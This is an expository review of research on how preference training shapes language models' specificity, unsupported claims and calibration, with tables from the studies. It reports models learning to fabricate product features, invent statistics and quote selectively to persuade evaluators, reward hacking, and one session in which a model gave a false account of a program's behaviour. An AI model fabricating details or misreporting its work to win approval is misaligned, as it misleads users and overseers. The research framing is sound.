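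The questions used to test vagueness were mostly about research on language processing. One asked how researchers had studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific version of the answer discussed models such as BERT and GPT and how developers can fine-tune them on ambiguous dialogues. The vague version listed objectives, data, technology, evaluation, applications and challenges, with almost no detail on any of them. The reward models preferred the vague version, but most of the human judges preferred the specific one.

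The four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, so on this feature they predicted human judgement no better than chance. The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement "miscalibration", but it is unrelated to whether confidence matches accuracy.

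The result counts against the simple claim that preference training rewards specificity. If reward models score a vague survey above a concrete explanation, training on those scores should make a chatbot vaguer. The human judgements also suggest that people value detail more than reward models' scores reflect, although the judges were three of the researchers, chosen because the questions were technical.

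Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models learn this preference because vague statements are harder to falsify, so raters penalize them less. In the earlier formula, a specific answer loses $s+L$ if a rater catches an error, while a vague answer contains nothing to catch. This would favor vague answers only if raters caught a fair share of errors. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of them, so this probably isn't the whole explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test it, which they could have done by checking whether the specific answers that raters rejected contained more errors.

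Another possible explanation is that the reward models scored answers higher when they seemed to cover more. The rewriting instructions asked for a vague version that touches on a wider range of topics and a specific version that goes deeper into one, at roughly the same length, so breadth changed along with specificity. A vague rewrite of the reply about the Ostrey Bridge would say that its opening reflected planning, funding, engineering and local needs. A reward model might score that above a reply giving a date, but this wouldn't show whether it would score "1931" above "14 May 1931".

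Another result in the same study may point the other way. Reward models chose the longer rewrites 60.1% of the time, while people chose them only 33.7% of the time. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one adds "jogging or cycling", "at least 30 minutes daily" and a reduction in cortisol, a stress hormone, and replaces "improves" with "may experience". If the other long rewrites were similar, the reward models' preference for length was partly a preference for detail, although the long rewrites also hedged more.

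More direct evidence comes from an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), described by Lamparth and colleagues. Wang and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the scores of a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with the verdicts of a strong LLM judge. For 10 of 17 features, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with the feature, while the judge favoured answers without it. These included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. This result is close to what the second step of the chain predicts. It doesn't necessarily contradict the vagueness result, since a list of headings and an invented quotation can both make an answer look fuller than it is. Wang and colleagues caution that a chatbot won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

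### Training reward models against vagueness

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new examples to the reward models' training data. They took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the vague version. They used 1,000 such examples for vagueness and similar sets for the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

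| Feature | Change in how often the reward models chose the answer with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists and other structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

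The repair clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. The reward models also chose long answers less often, but their disagreement with people over length changed too little to distinguish from chance. Average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

However, this repair could increase unsupported detail. The new examples train a reward model to prefer specific answers to vague ones, but the procedure doesn't check whether the specifics are true. A reward model that generalized this preference too broadly might score "14 May 1931" further above "1931" than before. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the repaired reward models on fixed pairs of answers and did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a chatbot's claims is unknown.

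### Penalizing length and getting overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues trained chatbots and found that correcting one bias can strengthen another, which they call reward bias substitution. They started with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, and used the same Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues audited. They trained with GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To discourage long answers, they subtracted $\lambda/100$ per token from the reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four chatbots at each setting.

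| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

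The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at the strongest setting the chatbot also became more confident and much less accurate on open questions. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the penalty a success. Calibration worsened mainly because accuracy fell. Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=8$, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The four chatbots trained with $\lambda=8$ varied considerably in trivia accuracy, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%.

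Lamparth and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the link between length and hedging. Models can write more when they are unsure, because they qualify and elaborate, and reward models give hedged answers lower scores. A length penalty lowers those scores further. At $\lambda=8$, an answer that includes "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" loses at least 0.56 points for the phrase's length alone, in addition to anything the reward model deducts for the doubt. Training then favours the unhedged answer, even if the developer only wanted to remove padding.

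This mechanism is plausible, but Lamparth and colleagues inferred it from other studies and did not count hedges in their own chatbots' answers. It also explains only part of the result, since dropping a hedge doesn't make a trivia answer wrong.

The run without a penalty matters more for the hypothesis. It used a reward model that penalizes hedges, according to Fein and colleagues' tests, but the chatbot's confidence and accuracy didn't change. So optimizing a chatbot against a biased reward model doesn't always make it more confident.

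This null result has several limitations. Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions, which may have raised its confidence before the experiment began. The run was short, at 600 steps, and updated only a small set of added weights. Its prompts were general requests, which seldom call for a numerical confidence rating. Leng and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of prompts matters. After ordinary PPO, the estimated confidence of Llama's direct answers was close to 100% on some of the six tests but only about 90% on others. It was close to 100% on all six only when some of the training prompts included a request for a confidence score. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure specificity, so their chatbots could have started giving more exact dates without any change in stated confidence.

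### Why fixed tests can miss a failed repair

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward model, the repair and the test answers stay the same, so every test score is identical, and only the chatbot's starting model changes. Training still improves one chatbot and harms another, because the starting model determines which answers training can reinforce.

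They also give a practical example, a published length correction by Huang and colleagues (2025). It cut the average correlation between reward and length across a whole set of answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares a chatbot's answers only with other answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When each of the five corrected reward models picked the best of 64 answers, two picked worse answers than before. Lamparth and colleagues got better results when they applied Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction to length, which improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for one.

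Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a chatbot on the repaired reward, or at least using that reward to select answers, and then measuring features that the repair didn't target. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. For a repair aimed at vagueness, the most useful extra measurement would be how many of the chatbot's new details are true.

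## What models assert after training on approval

To judge whether a chatbot's new details are unsupported, researchers need a record of the information it had when it wrote them. Nobody has such a record for the opening date of the Ostrey Bridge, but researchers can write one for a shop they invent.

### A shop assistant with a known list of facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested two small models from Meta, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, as shop assistants. Each customer was choosing between three products, such as televisions, and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot had a list of each product's features, which the customer could not see. Each of the 1,200 scenarios had three versions, in which the cheapest product was listed as having the required feature, lacking it, or "not specified". The researchers varied the cheapest product because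 the customer most hopes to find the required feature at a low price. A language model then classified what the chatbot claimed about the feature in each reply.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF, as percentages of replies.

| Feature on the chatbot's list | Claimed the feature | Left it uncertain | Denied the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
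| not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

The middle row most closely matches the problem of unsupported detail, because the chatbot had no information about the feature. After training, it still claimed that the product had the feature in more than four replies out of five. Such claims rose similarly in Llama 2 7B, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent. In one scenario, a customer needed a microwave with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, Llama 3 8B replied that the list wasn't clear about the cheapest model. After RLHF, it said that all three models had the button and recommended the cheapest.

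Because the three versions were equally common, the table also shows how much a customer could learn from a "yes". The share of Llama 3 8B's positive claims that were about features on its list fell from 73% before training to 39% after.

The chatbot had the same information before and after training, so a change in knowledge can't explain the result. The classifier also had a separate option for uncertain statements, so a reply that a television "might" have 8K resolution should not have counted as a positive claim. Liang and colleagues did not hold reply length fixed, and they measured whether the chatbot claimed a feature, not how precisely it described one.

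The training comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (2025). Although both papers call it RLHF, the rater was an LLM judge, Llama 3.1 70B, playing a customer. It read conversations with two shops' chatbots and rated one service as more satisfactory. The group checked the judge on ten scenarios with 30 people each, and the majority's choice matched the judge's every time, which is reassuring, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

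The judge never saw the feature list, so $d$, the share of errors that raters notice, is close to zero in the formula for guessing. The formula then predicts that a positive claim always scores higher than an honest "not specified". The experiment is therefore good evidence that optimization exploits a rater who can't check, but it doesn't show how much checking would have prevented the change.

### Claims compared with the model's own estimates

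Training might have made the chatbot worse at reading its list, in which case its false claims would be honest mistakes. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its internal belief, $p$. They then compared $p$ with what the chatbot had told the customer, using a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

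$$\mathrm{BI} = 1-|r|, \qquad r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, $q$ is the share of claims that are positive, and $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs, and an index near 0 means they follow the beliefs closely. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech made without regard for truth, as opposed to lying.

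RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model made more positive claims, especially when its belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

The index can also rise because a model lowers its threshold for claiming a feature. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and it claims a feature whenever its belief exceeds 50%. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 10%, the index rises to 0.48, although the model's beliefs still completely determine its claims. A lower threshold could therefore produce a rise as large as the one Liang and colleagues found. The formula for guessing also predicts a lower threshold when raters miss errors.

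Either reading supports the view that the models' claims changed more than their beliefs. But the measure of belief is crude. It allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model couldn't answer that the list left the feature unspecified. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that the probability of a single token may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

### Unverified claims and weasel words

The chatbots had learned these habits in a shop, so Liang and colleagues also tested them elsewhere. They wrote BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which a chatbot plays one of 100 roles, such as financial adviser or health consultant. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, looked for four faults in each reply:

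- *Unverified claims* are confident assertions without evidence.
- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest it may help".
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks.
- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no substance.

The table shows how much more often, in percent, each fault appeared after RLHF. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well people agreed when they looked for the same faults. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

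| Fault | Shop | BullshitEval | Political questions | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 | 0.18 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 | 0.03 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 | 0.11 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 | 0.18 |

The effects were much smaller outside the shop, but all in the same direction. Unverified claims and weasel words both became more common, so the training did more than replace hedges with flat statements. One customer insisted on HDR (high dynamic range), which the list didn't specify for any of the three televisions. After RLHF, the chatbot called two of them "likely to have HDR capability". This claim is hedged but still unsupported, and it encourages a purchase.

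The figures for weasel words are the least trustworthy. The judge's instructions gave "might" and "could" as examples, so an honest hedge could count as a fault. Ten people judged each of 30 replies for each fault, and the LLM judge matched their majority on 83% of the replies for weasel words, 90% for unverified claims and 70% for the other two. But people hardly agreed with one another about weasel words, so their majority is a weak standard for that category. In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning first, and 89% to 96% of their verdicts agreed with it, but Liang and colleagues admit that the reasoning probably influenced them.

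They also estimated how much each fault harmed customers in the shop, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as −1 and buying nothing as 0. An unverified claim lowered a customer's result by 0.58 before RLHF and 0.53 after, not a significant change, but there were many more such claims after RLHF. Paltering became more harmful, going from −0.49 to −0.89, while weasel words no longer had a significant effect.

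### Wrong answers that convinced people

An LLM judge supplied the approval in the shop, and people may be harder to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in that time. Evaluators earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a reason to try.

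Wen and colleagues trained the model with PPO against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Measure | Reward from judged arguments | Reward from Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

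The model's accuracy barely changed. After training with the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In a similar test, students had ten minutes to judge each computer program, and their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

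Some of the trained model's arguments relied on invented detail. One question concerned the effects of redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The untrained model's argument for the wrong answer was general, while the trained model's argument for the same answer included what looked like quotations, with estimates of billions of dollars a year in economic benefits. Wen and colleagues classify these statistics as fabricated. An evaluator accepted the answer, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

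In other cases the trained model quoted the passage selectively. For example, it argued that characters called the Belphins were an alien race and cited lines that seemed to fit. The Belphins are robots, but an evaluator wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed". Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented evidence because a quick search of the text will find each quotation.

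These examples call for some caution because the model already fabricated evidence before RLHF, though less convincingly, and Wen and colleagues don't count how often either version did so. The trained model's arguments also became more consistent, whereas earlier ones sometimes defended one answer and then the other. The acceptance rates therefore reflect an overall change in style, of which specific details are only one part.

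In a control run that rewarded correctness, accuracy rose, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the approval rewards. This supports the view that the approval rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in that study's code. The training program cut the passages so short that GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, and the reward models did not receive the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

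Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. They also told the reward model to judge correctness and marked in its prompt which quotations matched the story word for word. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates real raters, who don't have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

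When Chandna and colleagues put the two problems back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling as the reward rose. They conclude that the remaining changes eliminated reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the intended task). But Wen and colleagues had originally reported a similar pattern of rising reward and flat accuracy. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the remaining errors in their improved model could still have been unusually convincing.

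The flaws make the study much weaker evidence about RLHF in general. They also make it resemble the Ostrey Bridge case, where neither the chatbot nor the rater has the answer. The same is true of the unspecified features in the shop. In both experiments, training on approval taught models to argue more convincingly for things they could not know. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and its judge the answer, training improved accuracy instead.

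### How far the results reach

All of these trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and far larger ones have since replaced them. The shop training was also unusually narrow. It used 10,000 comparisons about shopping and rewarded only satisfaction, while commercial developers combine many kinds of data and often ask raters to consider accuracy. The training's effect on general tests was modest. Liang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's average score on the hallucination questions in TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, fell from 0.44 to 0.43. Its question-answering score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize hallucinated answers, fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

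A sales role can encourage unsupported claims without additional training. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues told chatbots to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chatbot with nothing to sell might therefore change less under the same preference training.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four older models on HH-RLHF and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before PPO or DPO began, so optimization against a reward model was not the main cause. Raters' preferences could still have contributed, because supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate answers that raters had chosen.

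Much stronger models can also state unsupported details as fact. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 session in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was working on a research project. The model gave accurate tables of results, but it also gave a false account of what one program did and made two other unsupported claims, all in the same tone as the measured numbers. After the user noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents, the model acknowledged making the claims up. This is a single incident, and it doesn't show whether preference training was the cause.

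### Ratings after the consequences

Liang and colleagues recommend a fix from their earlier paper, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the rater gives a verdict after seeing a simulated outcome. The simulated customer still talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, and the customer learns whether the product meets the requirement before comparing the two shops. The rest of the training is ordinary PPO or DPO.

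A chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. If the rating comes after the customer learns the truth, the claim no longer earns a reward. For this to work, the simulation must use the product's actual features rather than the chatbot's description of them.

In *RLHS*, Llama 2 7B trained with PPO on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customers' actual results averaged −0.71. The results use the same scale as the estimates of harm above, where 1 means a suitable product at the lowest available price. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the results to 0.18. With DPO, it raised the results from −0.51 to 0.18. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Hindsight training also worked when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes,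 though slightly less well (0.12 instead of 0.18).

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

| Measure | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
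| Customer's actual result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. The study covered just ten scenarios and had no group with an untrained chatbot. It therefore shows that hindsight training worked better than training on immediate ratings, but not that training on immediate ratings made the chatbot worse for real customers.

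Training on hindsight feedback can't penalize an omission the customer never discovers. In one scenario, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks a customer needed, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one and wrongly called it the only suitable choice. The customer bought it, found that it had the right racks, and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals everything about all three products, but real customers rarely learn that much.

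The method might work even for facts that nobody looks up. Suppose the simulator generates the bridge's opening date without looking it up or seeing the chatbot's answer, and gives 14 May a 15% chance. With the earlier values for a right date, a wrong date and the bare year, "14 May 1931" would then score lower on average than "1931". The simulator wouldn't need the real date, but its probabilities would have to reflect its uncertainty. If it were as overconfident in 14 May as the chatbot, it would confirm the guess and reward it.

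## Calibration before and after preference training

A simulator that supplies its own probabilities can correct a chatbot only if those probabilities are accurate. Pretrained language models often have accurate probabilities, at least for exam questions, but they tend to be overconfident after post-training. Post-training includes more than preference training, so it is hard to tell how much of this overconfidence comes from raters' preferences.

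### The multiple-choice results of 2022 and 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of each option's letter as the model's confidence in that option. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on many tests, including MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. In a quick side experiment, they tested a version trained with RLHF, which looked badly miscalibrated.

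OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same pattern. On part of MMLU, the pretrained GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007, so its confidence was off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, its ECE on the same questions was 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI's post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and extra rewards for safe behaviour, so we can't tell from this result which of them worsened calibration. The higher ECE also doesn't mean that the model became less accurate. OpenAI credits RLHF with large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

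A multiple-choice test reveals little about unsupported detail, because the person who writes the options decides how specific the answers are. If the options are four years, the model can't name a day. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options, because without them its probability would be divided among different wordings and more specific versions of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". "1931" and "14 May 1931" would split the probability in the same way, even though both can be true. A model that moves from 60% to 92% on option B also still answers just "B", so the tone of its reply doesn't change.

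In another test, closer to the bridge problem, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. These models had only been pretrained, so some bias against rejecting every specific answer existed before preference training.

### How a reward sharpens a model's probabilities

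Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised by their RLHF result, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's answers on whatever earns the most reward. The formula for the optimal model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the starting model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and is calibrated, so the first answer is right in 60% of such cases. If the reward model scores the first answer one point higher and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2$, or about 7.4:

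$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{2}\approx 11.1, \qquad \frac{11.1}{1+11.1}\approx 0.92.$$

The model now gives the first answer 92% of the time. If that answer is still right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 32 percentage points. If the reward model favours the second answer instead, that answer's probability rises to 83% although it is right only 40% of the time, so the model is overconfident by 43 points. Sharpening causes overconfidence only when the reward doesn't track correctness. A reward model that always gave the extra point to the right answer would make the model more accurate as well as more confident.

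If the reward model scores every day equally for the Ostrey Bridge question, the relative odds of the days stay the same. Training could then make the chatbot name a day almost every time without making its choice of day any more consistent. A researcher who asked the question 20 times would still get conflicting answers. But if the reward model happened to score 14 May above the other days, the chatbot would repeat that date across conversations, and a researcher relying on a consistency check would mistake the repetition for knowledge.

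Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration by raising its temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which a model draws its words. A temperature of $T$ divides the logarithm of the odds by $T$, and the same temperature, 2.5, worked on three different tests. In the example with two answers, 2.5 would lower 92% to 72%, and getting back to 60% would take a temperature of about 5.9. That temperature would be wrong for other questions, because an answer that started at 90% would rise to 98.5% after the same training, and a temperature of 5.9 would then lower it to 67%.

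A single temperature can restore calibration on every question only if training multiplied the log-odds by about the same factor on each one. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted to one dataset often doesn't work on another, so the 2022 model may have been unusually easy to recalibrate.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence to *preference collapse*, in which a model favours the chosen answer of a pair more strongly than raters do:

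$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x).$$

The bridge example met this condition when raters preferred the full date 75% of the time and the chatbot gave it in nearly 99% of its replies. This can result from a weak penalty for drifting or from how often the starting model already gives the full date. If it does so 60% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 82%, still more than the raters' 75%.

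Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The preference-trained models they tested had expected calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.20. Fine-tuning on questions with known answers, with an added penalty for miscalibration in one version, cut this to between 0.02 and 0.07. This improvement doesn't confirm their explanation, because training on correct letters should improve calibration whatever damaged it.

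### Free-text answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran a similar test without lettered options. They drew 50 answers to each question from the model and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer.

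In more than 650 experiments on maths and trivia, pretrained models that answered with a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Their explanation is that pretraining penalizes miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could predict text better by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. Pretraining should produce such an easy improvement, as long as the model can tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after them, although it doesn't rule it out.

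Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of Mistral 7B: one with only pretraining, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Comparing these versions separates the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning, which the GPT-4 comparison could not do. The prompts contained five example answers in a fixed style, and the researchers grouped answers regardless of wording, so a change in tone or length is unlikely to explain the result. However, the result comes from one family of small models.

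Good calibration of this kind doesn't prevent unsupported detail. In the bridge example, resampling gave 15% confidence in the day, 14 May, and 100% confidence in the year, 1931, and both figures could be perfectly calibrated. But every answer states an exact day, and a user who asks once sees only one answer.

Calibration can also suffer without any post-training. Pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about school maths problems. Among 50 answers to a problem, the most common one was almost always right, but its share of the answers was much lower than its accuracy. Many current chatbots reason before they answer, so the good calibration of short replies may not apply to them even before preference training.

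### Confidence in words and numbers

A model's stated confidence can change differently from its output probabilities. Sharpening changes how often the model gives an answer, but the model may have learned from ordinary writing that people are often wrong about obscure dates, and its stated confidence could still reflect that. A model could therefore give the same date in 92% of conversations and still say it is 60% sure.

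In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three question-answering tests. They found that the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their output probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). That was encouraging for users, who can ask a chatbot how sure it is but can't usually see its probabilities. However, the study compared two measures in finished models, so it doesn't show that training left the calibration of stated confidence intact.

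A newer experiment suggests that it does not. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on MMLU before and after post-training. They measured the probability the models gave each answer letter, first with a plain-text prompt and then in the chat format that products use, which marks who wrote each message. They also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options as a percentage. The table gives the ECE.

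| Model | Letters: pretrained | Letters: post-trained, plain text | Letters: post-trained, chat | Stated: pretrained | Stated: post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
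| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Post-training made both kinds of confidence less well calibrated in every model. It raised the ECE of the letter probabilities by 13 points on average, and the chat format added almost 3 more. Accuracy rose by about 4 points, but the models became much more overconfident. Before the chat format was added, the increase in ECE ranged from 2 points in the larger Llama to 32 in the smaller Gemma, so the differences between developers' methods could be worth studying.

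In this experiment, stated percentages were much worse calibrated than letter probabilities, which appears to contradict Tian and colleagues. The difference probably comes from how confidence was tested. The probabilities of the four letters must add up to 100%, but a model can say it is 80% sure of each option. Because only one option in four is right, such a model would have an ECE of 0.55. Tian and colleagues asked models about their own answers, which are right far more often than one time in four. Their result may still hold for that case, but this experiment shows that post-trained models also express high confidence in answers they would not have chosen.

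Whether preference training inflates stated confidence seems to depend on what it rewards. Leng and colleagues found that confidence rose to near-certainty when some training prompts asked for a rating, but Lamparth and colleagues saw no change in a run that didn't focus on ratings.

### Overconfidence without raters

Reinforcement learning can also increase overconfidence when the reward comes from an answer key. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on maths problems with RLVR and tested it on a 2024 maths competition. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. The model got more answers right, but a version of the ECE that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy still rose from 0.31 to 0.36. The model was already very overconfident before this training, so RLVR made an existing problem worse.

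The sharpening formula explains why an answer key can have this effect. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same one-point gap as in the example with two answers. This does no harm on the training problems, because the right answer gains probability. On new problems, the model may still commit to a single answer, but there is no key to ensure that it is the right one.

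Ma and colleagues give a proof that, without a term to preserve variety, the best possible model under RLVR puts all its probability on one correct solution. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since any mixture of correct solutions would earn the same reward. But all correct solutions to a maths problem reach the same final answer, so the best model would still be 100% confident in that answer.

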